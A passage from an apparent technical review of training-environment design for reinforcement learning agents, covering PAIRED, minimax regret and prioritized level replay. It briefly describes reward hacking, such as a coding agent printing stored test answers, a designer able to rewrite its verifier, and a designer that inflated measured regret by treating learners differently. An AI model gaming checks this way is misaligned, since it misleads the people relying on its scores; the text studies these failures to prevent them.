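# Using a learned designer to adjust an agent's training environment

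## What a degenerate strategy is and how a designer can intervene

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The environment is usually a simulation, such as a maze, a video game, a model of a robot, or, for an agent built on a language model, a set of files and tools. Sometimes the agent settles into a degenerate strategy, which is behaviour that training rewards, or at least fails to correct, although nobody meant to teach it.

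One remedy is to change the environment and leave the agent's learning method as it is. A second learned system, the designer, can make those changes while the agent trains. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) contains an early proposal for a designer that learns by interacting with an agent that is still learning. Its proposed uses include matching games to a player's level and controlling traffic signals.

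### Agents, policies, returns and levels

At each step the agent observes something about the state of the environment and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, normally a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from one attempt at the task, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

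Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Policy gradient methods, which are widely used, estimate how the expected return would change if each action became slightly more likely, then repeatedly make small changes to the policy to increase that return.

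*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same vocabulary to language models. The model is the policy, its actions are mostly text and tool calls, and an observation might be the output of code it has just run. The reward often comes from a verifier, a program that checks the agent's work.

Most training environments have settings that someone must fill in, such as where the obstacles stand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, call an environment with such free parameters underspecified. Fixing all of them gives one concrete level, for example a single maze layout, and the changing sequence or mixture of levels that an agent trains on is its curriculum. (Names vary a good deal in this literature. The agent also goes by student or protagonist,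 and the designer by teacher, adversary or generator.)

### Three kinds of degenerate strategy

A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a quite different policy would earn more. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example small enough to work by hand. An agent starts at the left end of a row of squares and can step left or right. Each period costs it 1 on the leftmost square, 2 on any square in the middle, and nothing on the rightmost. With five squares and $\gamma = 0.9$, staying at the left end forever costs 10 in total, while walking to the right end and staying there costs about 5.9. Now suppose the agent's policy is "always go left". If it steps right once and then falls back into its habit, its total cost rises to 10.9, so the first move towards the better strategy looks like a mistake. The gradient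 shows why the agent cannot get out:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi(s)} = \eta_\pi(s)\,\big[\,Q_\pi(s,\text{right}) - Q_\pi(s,\text{left})\,\big]$$

In this formula $\ell$ is the expected cost, $\pi(s)$ is the probability of stepping right from square $s$, $\eta_\pi(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends on that square, and $Q_\pi$ is the cost of taking one step and then following the old policy. The agent never visits the squares further along, so $\eta_\pi$ and the gradient are both zero for them, whatever those squares contain. On the first square the bracket is positive, which pushes down the probability of stepping right, but that probability is already zero.

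Training can settle on a suboptimal policy even when the gradients are exact. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) computed exact gradients in a small grid with a larger and a smaller reward in different corners, and about a quarter of their random starting policies still ended up suboptimal. A bonus for keeping the policy random removed the problem in that grid, so changing the environment is not the only remedy. Training can also stall because, as *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out, a policy that never reaches a rewarding state has a gradient of exactly zero, however poor it is.

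Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent earns reward through a flaw in the verifier or reward function without doing the intended task. For example, a verifier might give a coding agent a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a fixed list of tests. A program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers would get the full reward without solving the problem. Since that is the maximum return, the agent cannot find a policy that scores better in training.

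In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct but the agent still learns the wrong goal. The standard example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent became good at dodging enemies and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, and going right appears to be easier to learn.

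These failures look different to an observer. A local optimum shows up as a low return, if the observer knows what a good return would be. A reward hack looks like success until someone inspects what the agent did. A misgeneralized goal may be undetectable during training, because the agent does complete the task on the training levels.

### Why fixed and random environments leave them in place

More training in the same environment does not fix any of this. The agent in the row of squares repeats the same attempt from the same square, where the gradient still points against stepping right, and it learns nothing about the squares it never visits. The coding agent uses its trick more often, because training raises the probability of whatever earned reward. When an agent has learned the wrong goal, more training does not correct it if the levels are what *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via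 Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls non-distinguishing, meaning that every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one. Such levels never produce a training signal against pursuing the wrong goal well, no matter how many the agent plays.

The usual first response is domain randomization, training on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution that does not adapt to the agent. Sometimes this is enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and in the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. But the method works only if situations that correct the degenerate strategy turn up often enough, and they may not, for a few reasons.

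Dennis and colleagues note that randomly placed blocks are unlikely to form walls, so an agent that trains on them may never meet anything like a maze. If each square of a grid holds a block with probability one quarter, a wall across ten particular squares appears in about one level in a million. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues more generally that as the space of possible levels grows, the levels most useful for learning can become so improbable that random sampling rarely or never produces them.

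Averaging causes trouble too. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels on which the right and wrong goals require different behavior, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. In practice, training stops within some $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's average return, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can stop at the wrong-goal policy. This argument is the core of a theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which shows only that this outcome is possible. It did occur in their experiments, where domain randomization kept producing the wrong goal until corrective levels made up roughly 10% of training in two grid worlds and 1% in a third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore be too little in other environments.

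Finally, a fixed distribution does not adjust to what the agent can already do. Li and colleagues describe this problem in language models trained on static data, where material that is too hard can make training unstable and the model soon stops learning from material that is too easy.

### What a designer can change

A designer can deliberately put the agent in the corrective situation, but only if the people running the training let the designer control what is needed to create that situation.

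| What the designer changes | Local optimum | Wrong goal | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layouts and starting positions | Yes, by starting attempts where the better strategy pays quickly | Yes, by separating the intended goal from its stand-in | No, unless the trick needs one particular layout |
| Physics | Often, by offering easier versions first | Only if the two goals differ under the new physics | Rarely |
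| Rules and payoffs | Yes, by making the bad habit costly or the first step cheap | Sometimes, if the new payoffs tell the goals apart | Sometimes, at the risk of opening new flaws |
| The verifier | Sometimes, through partial credit | No, if it was already correct | Yes |

In the row of squares, starting some attempts on the fourth square makes the gradient favour going right. Stepping right from there gives a total penalty of 12.3, against 12.7 for stepping left, even if the agent then returns to its old behaviour. Bhandari and Russo prove that finite problems like this one have no bad stationary points if the policy is unrestricted and every state has some chance of being the starting state. Practical methods often begin with starts close to the goal and move them back as the agent improves. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, a survey by Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020),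 lists starting positions as one of several controls, along with goals, reward functions, opponents and the environment's dynamics. It traces changing the dynamics back to 1985, when researchers trained a controller to balance a pole on a cart by starting with long, light poles and moving gradually to shorter, heavier ones.

Changing the payoffs can keep an agent from settling on a poor strategy. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), agents trained without a curriculum converged to suboptimal strategies. Agents that began in modified environments, with a penalty of 0.5 per time step, learned to hunt together and later earned substantially more than they could have by foraging alone. People chose those changes by hand, but a learned designer could search for them. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (Park, Margolis and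 Agrawal, 2024) adds some less obvious controls from robotics: what the robot observes, how its outputs become motor commands, and when an attempt ends early. Changing payoffs is riskier than changing layouts, because a per-step penalty meant to discourage idling also rewards an agent for ending the attempt quickly.

A new layout does not fix a faulty reward check. If the coding agent can still read the expected answers, it will earn full marks on every new problem. A designer that searches for levels where the agent scores badly will not detect this, because the scores come from the same faulty check. The guarantees about wrong goals have the same limit, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on the corrective levels. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such corner cases.

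Many systems do not let the designer change the verifier, because a designer that can rewrite it can also make it trivially easy to pass. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model acts as designer and may alter only the settings of a level generator, not the reward function or the evaluation set. This restriction stops the designer from cheating in one way, but it also stops it from repairing a flaw in the reward function that the agent has found. Work on repairing reward checks has to loosen this restriction.

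### The designer's loop

Whatever it controls, a designer works in a cycle:

1. Observe the agent. The designer collects attempts and records returns, success rates or types of failure. It need not look inside the agent: *EnvHarness* (2026) treats the agent as a black box and works from its outputs alone.
2. Change the environment. In *EnvHarness* this means wrapping a base environment $E$ in a series of modifications, $E' = (w_k \circ \dots \circ w_1)(E)$, chosen to expose the agent's weaknesses on a given task.
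3. Let the agent train in the changed environment, for anything from a single update to a full training run.
4. Score the change, and use the score to decide what to try next.

The order and pace of the loop vary between systems. *SEAL* (2026), a system for language-model agents, runs the loop once per policy update. It collects eight attempts at each of 32 prompts, diagnoses the failures, updates the policy on those attempts, and only then revises the interface the agent will use for its tasks in the next round. Its rewards and verifier stay fixed throughout.

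Written as mathematics, the cycle is a two-level optimization. Let $e$ be the environment that the designer chooses, $J(\pi; e)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ in it, and $F$ the designer's score:

$$\max_{e}\; F\big(\pi^*(e),\, e\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^*(e) \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi; e)$$

The agent solves the inner problem by maximizing return in whatever environment it gets. The designer solves the outer problem and can influence the agent only through $e$. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) treats $e$ much like a learning rate, as a setting that a standard search algorithm tunes using the results of the inner loop.

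The outcome then depends on $F$, which Park and colleagues set to the agent's return in the unmodified test environment. This guards against the designer producing an environment that the agent masters easily but that no longer resembles the task, since success there doesn't count toward $F$.

In practice, designers only approximate this scheme. Training the agent to its optimum before every change is rarely practical, so most designers respond to a half-trained policy. Park and colleagues note that adjusting several parts of an environment at once is a non-convex problem, so the designer's search can get stuck in a local optimum, much as the agent's can. Performance on the target tasks at the end of training matters most, but it is hard to optimize directly. Portelas and colleagues describe the common alternative of rewarding the designer for a proxy, such as the agent's recent learning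 progress or the diversity of its tasks. Dennis and colleagues use regret, the gap between the best return achievable on a level and the return the agent gets there. Any proxy can diverge from what the people running the training want the agent to do, and a designer that optimizes it too well is then open to the same kinds of failure as the agent it trains.

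## Rewarding the designer for the agent's regret

The simplest adversarial designer earns reward when the agent does badly. Its reward is $-U^\theta(\pi)$, where $U^\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of the agent's policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train it to produce levels where that return is low. This seems like a good way to correct degenerate strategies, because the designer searches for levels the agent cannot yet handle, such as those with a new arrangement of walls.

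A designer trained to minimize the agent's return gets the most reward from levels that no policy can solve. In a maze, it can wall in the goal and get the highest possible reward whatever the agent does. *PAIRED* (Jaques and Dennis, 2021) shows a maze of this kind made by such a designer. The agent learns nothing from it, because a policy that never reaches a reward has a gradient of zero. The designer's training also stalls, because its reward is already at the maximum.

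Researchers can restrict such a designer by hand, for example by capping the force it may apply to a simulated robot, but they then have to know how much difficulty the agent can handle, which changes during training. Dennis and colleagues instead changed the designer's objective from minimizing the agent's return to maximizing its regret. An agent that scores zero in a maze has high regret if the maze is solvable, because a better policy would have reached the goal, but zero regret if the goal is walled in.

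### Three rules for choosing a policy

The formal setting starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state. It consists of actions $A$, observations $O$, states $S$, a transition function $\mathcal{T}$, an observation function $\mathcal{I}$, a reward function $\mathcal{R}$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. Dennis and colleagues add a set $\Theta$ of free parameters, which feed into the transition function:

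$$\mathcal{M} = \langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle$$

The parameters may differ at every time step, so a level is a sequence of settings. For a maze, the sequence describes one fixed layout, while for a robot it might list the outside forces at each time step. A designer is a function $\Lambda$ that takes the agent's current policy and returns a probability distribution over levels. Dennis and colleagues call the problem of choosing this function unsupervised environment design, and most later work uses that name.

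Deciding which levels to emphasize is closely related to an older question, which is how to rank policies when nobody knows what level they will face. Decision theorists call this decision under ignorance. Training on uniformly random levels corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all levels as equally likely and maximizes the average return. The designer that earns reward for failure corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which looks only at a policy's worst return. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule looks at a policy's largest regret. In order, they select

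$$\arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \text{uniform}}\big[U^\theta(\pi)\big]$$

$$\arg\max_\pi \, \min_\theta \, U^\theta(\pi)$$

$$\arg\min_\pi \, \max_\theta \Big[\max_{\pi'} U^\theta(\pi') - U^\theta(\pi)\Big]$$

A small example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a maze agent has three possible policies. *Rush* heads straight for the goal and gets stuck at the first wall. *Search* follows walls until it finds the goal, which wastes some time in open space. *Stay* never moves. Of the possible levels, 90% are easy and open, 4% are hard mazes, and 6% have the goal walled in. The table gives each policy's return, with its regret in brackets.

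| Policy | Easy | Hard | Impossible | Average return | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 10 (0) | 0 (6) | 0 (0) | 9.0 | 0 | 6 |
| Search | 8 (2) | 6 (0) | 0 (0) | 7.4 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay | 0 (10) | 0 (6) | 0 (0) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Uniform randomization selects Rush because hard mazes are too rare to affect the average much. Under maximin, all policies tie, including Stay and Search, because the impossible levels give every policy a worst return of 0. Minimax regret selects Search. The impossible levels don't affect this choice because the best achievable return on them is also 0.

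If a moving agent lost 1 point for a failed attempt, the maximin choice would be Stay, because its worst return would be 0, compared with -1 for the others. Rush and Search would then each have a regret of 1 on the impossible levels, but the minimax regret choice would still be Search, because its largest regret would remain 2.

Maximizing average return can favor a policy that fails on some level, however the levels are weighted. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels. One policy earns 75 on every level, which counts as success. Five specialists each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the other, with a different weak level for each. Under any weighting, the five specialists' scores average 80, so at least one specialist beats the reliable policy, and maximizing average return picks a specialist. Minimax regret picks the reliable policy because its largest regret is 25, compared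 with 100 for each specialist.

### How PAIRED works

Exact regret requires the best achievable return on every level, which is rarely available. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), uses a second learner, the antagonist, as a stand-in for the best policy. The designer, the agent (the protagonist) and the antagonist all start as randomly initialized neural networks, and training repeats these steps:

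1. The designer generates a level $\theta$.
2. The agent attempts the level and earns $U^\theta(\pi^P)$.
3. The antagonist attempts the same level and earns $U^\theta(\pi^A)$.
4. The algorithm estimates regret as the difference, $U^\theta(\pi^A) - U^\theta(\pi^P)$.
5. A reinforcement learning update trains the agent to make this number smaller.
6. Two further updates train the antagonist and the designer to make it larger.

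An impossible level now gives the designer no reward, because both learners score the same. The designer gets a positive reward only if the antagonist outscores the agent, which shows that a better result was possible.

In practice each learner makes several attempts at a level, and the estimate compares the antagonist's best attempt with the agent's average:

$$\text{Regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U^\theta(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U^\theta(\tau^P)\big]$$

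Here $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are individual attempts. Dennis and colleagues found that this made the designer's reward less noisy. It also means that a level the antagonist solves only once in several attempts still counts as solvable.

The agent and the antagonist train on the same levels, and neither has to use regret as its own reward. The agent cannot control the antagonist's score, so on any given level the policy that maximizes the agent's return also minimizes its regret. Dennis and colleagues tried both rewards and found that the ordinary environment reward produced more complex behaviour in the two learners. This is probably because regret adds noise from the other learner's performance, which a learner cannot observe or influence. They still used regret for both learners in their tests on unfamiliar mazes. The designer trained on regret throughout.

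A regret-maximizing designer often earns more from the easiest level that the agent fails than from the hardest solvable one, because many reward functions favour speed. In the maze experiments, reaching the goal earned $1 - 0.9\,M/T$, where $M$ is the number of steps taken and $T$ the limit. With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 10 steps earns 0.96, and one that needs 100 steps earns 0.64. If the agent fails both mazes, the designer earns 0.96 from the short one and only 0.64 from the long one. Once the agent can solve the short maze, the gap between its reward and the antagonist's shrinks to almost nothing there, and the long maze becomes the better choice. The curriculum therefore gets harder as the agent improves, without anyone having to define difficulty.

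Jaques and Dennis's argument assumes a perfect antagonist and an agent that scores zero everywhere. It also depends on the bonus for speed, because if every success were worth 1, short and long mazes would give the designer the same reward. The curriculum moves on only if the agent learns the easy level, and this requirement later turned out to be a problem.

### What the theorems guarantee

One of the two main results that Dennis and colleagues prove concerns the minimax regret decision rule itself, whatever algorithm is used to pursue it. Suppose every return is either a success, between $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$, or a failure, between $F_{min}$ and $F_{max}$, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure, $S_{min} - F_{max}$, is larger than the spread within either class. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then any minimax regret policy also succeeds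 on all of those levels.

Let $C$ be the gap. If a policy succeeds on every solvable level, its regret on those levels is at most the spread in payoffs among successes, and its regret on unsolvable levels is at most the spread among failures. Both spreads are smaller than $C$, so its regret is always below $C$. A policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least $C$ there, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

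These assumptions are restrictive. Under the maze reward above, successes earn from 0.1 to nearly 1 and failures earn 0, so the gap between a failure and the lowest-scoring success is 0.1, while the spread among successes is about 0.9. The theorem therefore does not cover the mazes as Dennis and colleagues scored them, although its conclusion might still hold. There may also be no policy that succeeds on every level, because the agent sees only part of each level and sometimes has to guess. Some regret is then impossible to remove, and *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) shows that this can make learning on other levels stop early.

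The other theorem concerns PAIRED itself. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three networks could improve its score by changing alone. Suppose also that the designer and antagonist are jointly a best response to the agent, so they could not do better even by changing together. Then the agent's policy is a minimax regret policy. To prove this, Dennis and colleagues treat the designer and antagonist as a single player that gains exactly what the agent loses, so the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games applies.

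The joint condition is important because it rules out a Nash equilibrium in which nothing has been learned. In this equilibrium, the designer always builds an impossible maze and neither learner ever moves. The antagonist cannot gain by learning to walk, because the goal is out of reach, and the designer cannot gain by opening the maze, because neither learner would walk to the goal. The joint condition excludes this case because opening the maze and learning to walk at the same time would increase the regret. Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the agent does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor.

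Neither theorem shows that training will reach such an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) that it probably will not. The original analysis assumes the agent chooses from a finite list of deterministic policies, whereas the actual algorithm adjusts the weights of several neural networks by gradient steps. The objective is neither convex in the agent's weights nor concave in the designer's, and training on such problems is often unstable. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) proves a result similar to these theorems for a version of PAIRED that also replays stored levels, but again only for an equilibrium.

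Monette and colleagues get a convergence guarantee by giving the designer a much simpler job. Their designer does not build levels. It has a finite list of $N$ levels and learns only the probability $y_i$ of choosing each one. For an agent with weights $x$, the two sides optimize

$$\min_x \max_y \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, \text{Regret}(\pi_x, \lambda_i) + \alpha H(y)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the $i$-th level, $H(y)$ is the entropy of the designer's choices and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The entropy term favours spreading the choices over many levels, and it gives the designer a single best response to each agent. If the designer also learns much faster than the agent, and some smoothness conditions hold, gradient training provably finds a policy that small changes can barely improve. The agent can still end up in a local optimum, so this is a weaker promise than minimax regret. The version they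 tested relaxes several of the assumptions. It beat earlier methods in two of three environments, but its largest gain came with a score other than regret, for which the proof does not hold.

### The original experiments

Dennis and colleagues first tested PAIRED in mazes on a 15 by 15 grid, with 169 free squares inside the border. The designer's first action placed the agent, its second placed the goal, and the next 50 each placed a wall. Placing a wall on an occupied square had no effect, so the designer could build fewer than 50 walls. The agent saw only a 5 by 5 patch of the grid and the direction it was facing, and used a recurrent network to remember where it had been.

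The experiments compared PAIRED with uniform randomization, a worst-case designer (the same system without the antagonist), and a version of the worst-case method that used populations of agents and designers. PAIRED's mazes began with short paths and few walls, and the solvable paths grew longer as the agent improved. The other methods did not produce this progression, and their agents learned to solve only shorter mazes.

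The researchers tested the agents on unseen layouts, with ten attempts by each of five separately trained agents. Agents from every method coped with an empty grid and a random layout of 50 blocks, though the worst-case designer's agents were noticeably weaker on the random layout. The differences were larger on hand-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the worst-case designer and 0% for randomization. In another, called Maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

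These results established the method, but they come from only 50 trials per layout, and PAIRED still failed most of the time on the hardest mazes. The researchers also chose its settings using a separate validation set that contained another labyrinth and another maze. This is legitimate, but it means the hard tests were somewhat similar to layouts used in development.

They also tried two versions without a fixed antagonist, in which regret was the gap between the best agent's performance and the average for its group. Both beat randomization and the worst-case designer on the difficult mazes, but neither matched the original version. This fits the theorem's requirement that the designer and antagonist coordinate, since neither version gives the designer a permanent antagonist to coordinate with.

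The second experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The designer added a twisting force to each joint at every time step. The agents first trained for 100 iterations without interference. Over the next 300, the researchers raised the designer's maximum force from a tenth of the agent's own strength to its full strength. After that, the worst-case designer drove the agent's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's designer left the task feasible, and its agents coped better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction.

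*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, describes another robotics trial that went wrong. Dennis and colleagues let the designer change a joint's resistance in the middle of an attempt, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the agent than to the antagonist. That increased the measured regret, but the two learners were no longer facing the same task, so the gap was a poor measure of what the agent could have achieved. The researchers never fully established how the designer told the learners apart. The two may have started to move differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which of them was in control. In the published hopper experiment, the designer could not treat the learners differently because it observed only the time step and both received the same forces.

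Jaques and Dennis also describe a follow-up in which an improved PAIRED designer built practice websites, starting with a few elements per page and gradually adding more. Agents trained on these sites succeeded on 75% of standard web-navigation tasks, four times the rate of the strongest curriculum baseline.

Later comparisons in mazes have been less favourable. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that PAIRED performed about as well as domain randomization on a standard set of test mazes. When they added locked doors, so that the agent needed a key to reach the goal, PAIRED did extremely poorly. They attribute this to the antagonist, which trains on the same levels as the agent, so if the agent has never needed a key, the antagonist probably hasn't either. When both fail, the estimated regret is zero,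 and the designer gets no reward for a level that is solvable and useful. This limits PAIRED's ability to correct a weakness that both learners share.

### Why the designer is hard to train

PAIRED's designer also has to solve a difficult reinforcement learning problem. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, point out that the designer must finish a whole level before it gets any feedback. In the original mazes, it makes 52 placements and then receives a single number, with no indication of which walls mattered. Each placement has 169 squares to choose from, so the number of possible mazes is enormous. Because both learners keep changing, a maze that earned a high reward early in training may earn nothing later.

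The start of the designer's training is especially hard because impossible levels produce no regret. Dennis and colleagues tried an alternative designer that filled in the grid one square at a time. Agents trained with it could solve mazes with paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they adopted. The researchers suspect that the alternative designer's initial random choices mostly produced impossible mazes, which gave it zero regret and so no information about how to improve.

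Mediratta and colleagues identified two further failures. In mazes, the designer's choices narrowed to a small set of layouts before training was over, and in one setting the mazes became steadily emptier. The designer had in effect settled into a poor strategy. To fix this, they tried giving the designer and both learners an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices varied.

The other failure appeared in a car-racing game in which the designer shapes a track by placing 12 control points. Early tracks exploited the agent's weaknesses so heavily that it never recovered. The antagonist learned to drive but the agent did not, so even very simple tracks produced a large gap between them and a high reward for the designer. Track complexity fell sharply after about 2 million steps. After 5 million, the agent still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily.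 The designer preferred easy levels, as in the earlier argument, but because the agent never learned them, the designer had no incentive to make harder ones.

For this they used behavioural cloning, in which one learner imitates another's actions. Since the antagonist already knows how to solve the level, it can act as a demonstrator. The agent's training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{RL} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi^A(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^P(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

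where $\mathcal{L}_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the antagonist's in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of imitation. In the one-way version only the agent imitates. In the two-way version the antagonist also imitates the agent.

The table shows Mediratta and colleagues' average results on 20 unseen racing tracks modelled on Formula One circuits and on 12 unseen mazes. The maze columns differ in how many walls the designer could place during training. The last row gives the strongest comparison method in each setting. Robust PLR generates levels at random and replays the promising ones, and ACCEL also edits them.

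| Method | Racing, mean return | Mazes solved, 25 walls | Mazes solved, 0 to 60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way imitation | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way imitation | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Replay or editing method | 531 (Robust PLR) | 64% (Robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

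The entropy bonus is the only single change that helped in all three settings, and most of the improvement seems to come from it. Imitation is less predictable. The two-way version gave the best racing result of any method when combined with the bonus, but on its own it made both maze results worse. Imitation also works against the designer's reward, which depends on a gap between the two learners that shrinks as they become more alike. The best variant was different in each setting, and the researchers tuned the strengths of the bonus and the imitation separately for each environment. The results show that a learned designer can compete with replay and editing, but they don't identify a configuration that would work unchanged in a new environment.

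Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned designer with a random level editor while keeping the antagonist-based regret score. In mazes, this did worse than adding the entropy bonus. On a simulated two-legged walker, it did better than PAIRED but not ACCEL.

Mead and colleagues address the delayed feedback more directly. Their designer builds the maze while the agent explores it, filling in each part just before it comes into view. Each construction decision then gets its own share of the score, based on what the agent does next, and no effort goes into parts of the maze that the agent never sees. They also drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its future reward. Training an antagonist is inefficient, which *PACE* (2026) gives as the motivation for replay methods. The new designer matched the replay methods in ordinary mazes and beat them when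 the agent needed a key. Its advantage grew when the training mazes went from 13 by 13 to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, where random generation rarely produces a maze that requires the key. The designer took about four times as long to train, which is hard to justify for small mazes, where replay does about as well.

### Setting difficulty with a control input

A designer can also avoid impossible levels without an antagonist. Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues (2021) built such a system, ARLPCG, at the game company Electronic Arts and described it in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation*. They wanted agents that could test new game levels and a designer that could help people make them. Their designer builds a platform course or racing track one segment at a time, adding a new one only when the agent nears the end of the existing ones.

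The designer receives a control input between -1 and 1, which also changes its reward. At the low end it earns more when the agent fails, and at the high end it earns more when the agent succeeds. It always earns some reward for the agent's progress towards the goal. By varying the input during training, the researchers produced one designer whose difficulty could be set with the input. In the platform game, the agent completed 97% of courses at the easiest setting and 69% at the hardest. The researchers didn't specify what makes a course hard, but at the hardest setting the average distance between platforms rose from 6.7 to 7.5 metres and their average size fell from 6.0 to 4.0 metres.

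This system relies on the agent continuing to learn. When Gisslén and colleagues froze a trained agent and trained only the designer, the designer converged on impossible jumps that the agent kept attempting. When the agent resumed learning, it stopped attempting them. The designer then earned more from jumps that were difficult but still worth trying, because an agent that refuses to jump makes no progress. This protection against impossible levels is weaker than PAIRED's, because no second learner shows that a level can be solved.

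On unseen platform courses, agents trained with ARLPCG succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 23% for agents trained on randomly varied courses and 8% for agents trained on a fixed set. In the racing game, the figures were 33%, 17% and 22%. Results varied widely between courses. The improvement depended on the control input. When the researchers held it at the easy setting throughout training, success fell to 17% in the platform game and 16% in the racing game, slightly below the rates for random variation.

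## Scoring, replaying and editing training levels

A designer can also choose levels without building them. A random generator proposes levels, the agent tries them, and the designer stores those that seem most useful for training. This approach doesn't train a network to build levels, so it avoids the delayed feedback that made PAIRED's designer hard to train. The quality of the curriculum depends on the score used to choose which levels the agent sees again.

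### Prioritized level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the basic method. It needs no control over how the generator works. Many simulators build each level from a random seed, so saving the seed is enough to bring the level back. Each training attempt follows four steps:

1. The algorithm decides at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
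2. It draws a new level from the generator, or an old one from the store.
3. The agent plays the level and learns from the attempt.
4. The algorithm updates the level's score and records when the agent played it.

The probability of replaying stored level $i$ has two parts:

$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h_j^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{\text{rank}(S_i)}$$

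The first part favours levels with a high score $S_i$, where rank 1 is the highest score. The second favours levels the agent has not played recently. Here $c$ counts all attempts so far, and $C_i$ is the count when the agent last played level $i$. The constant $\rho$ sets the balance between the two parts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the first part favours the top of the ranking. In a store of 200 levels, the top level gets about 17% of the weight in the first part if $\beta = 1$, and 99.9% if $\beta = 0.1$.

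The second part is needed because a level's score dates from the agent's last visit, and a level that was hard then may be easy now. In video-game experiments with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, Jiang and colleagues found that replay helped only when it used both parts.

Their score measures how wrong the agent's own predictions were. Most modern agents learn a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return from state $s$ onwards. The prediction error at step $t$ is

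$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the score is the average size of these errors over an attempt of length $T$, with errors further ahead counting for less:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big|\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k\Big|$$

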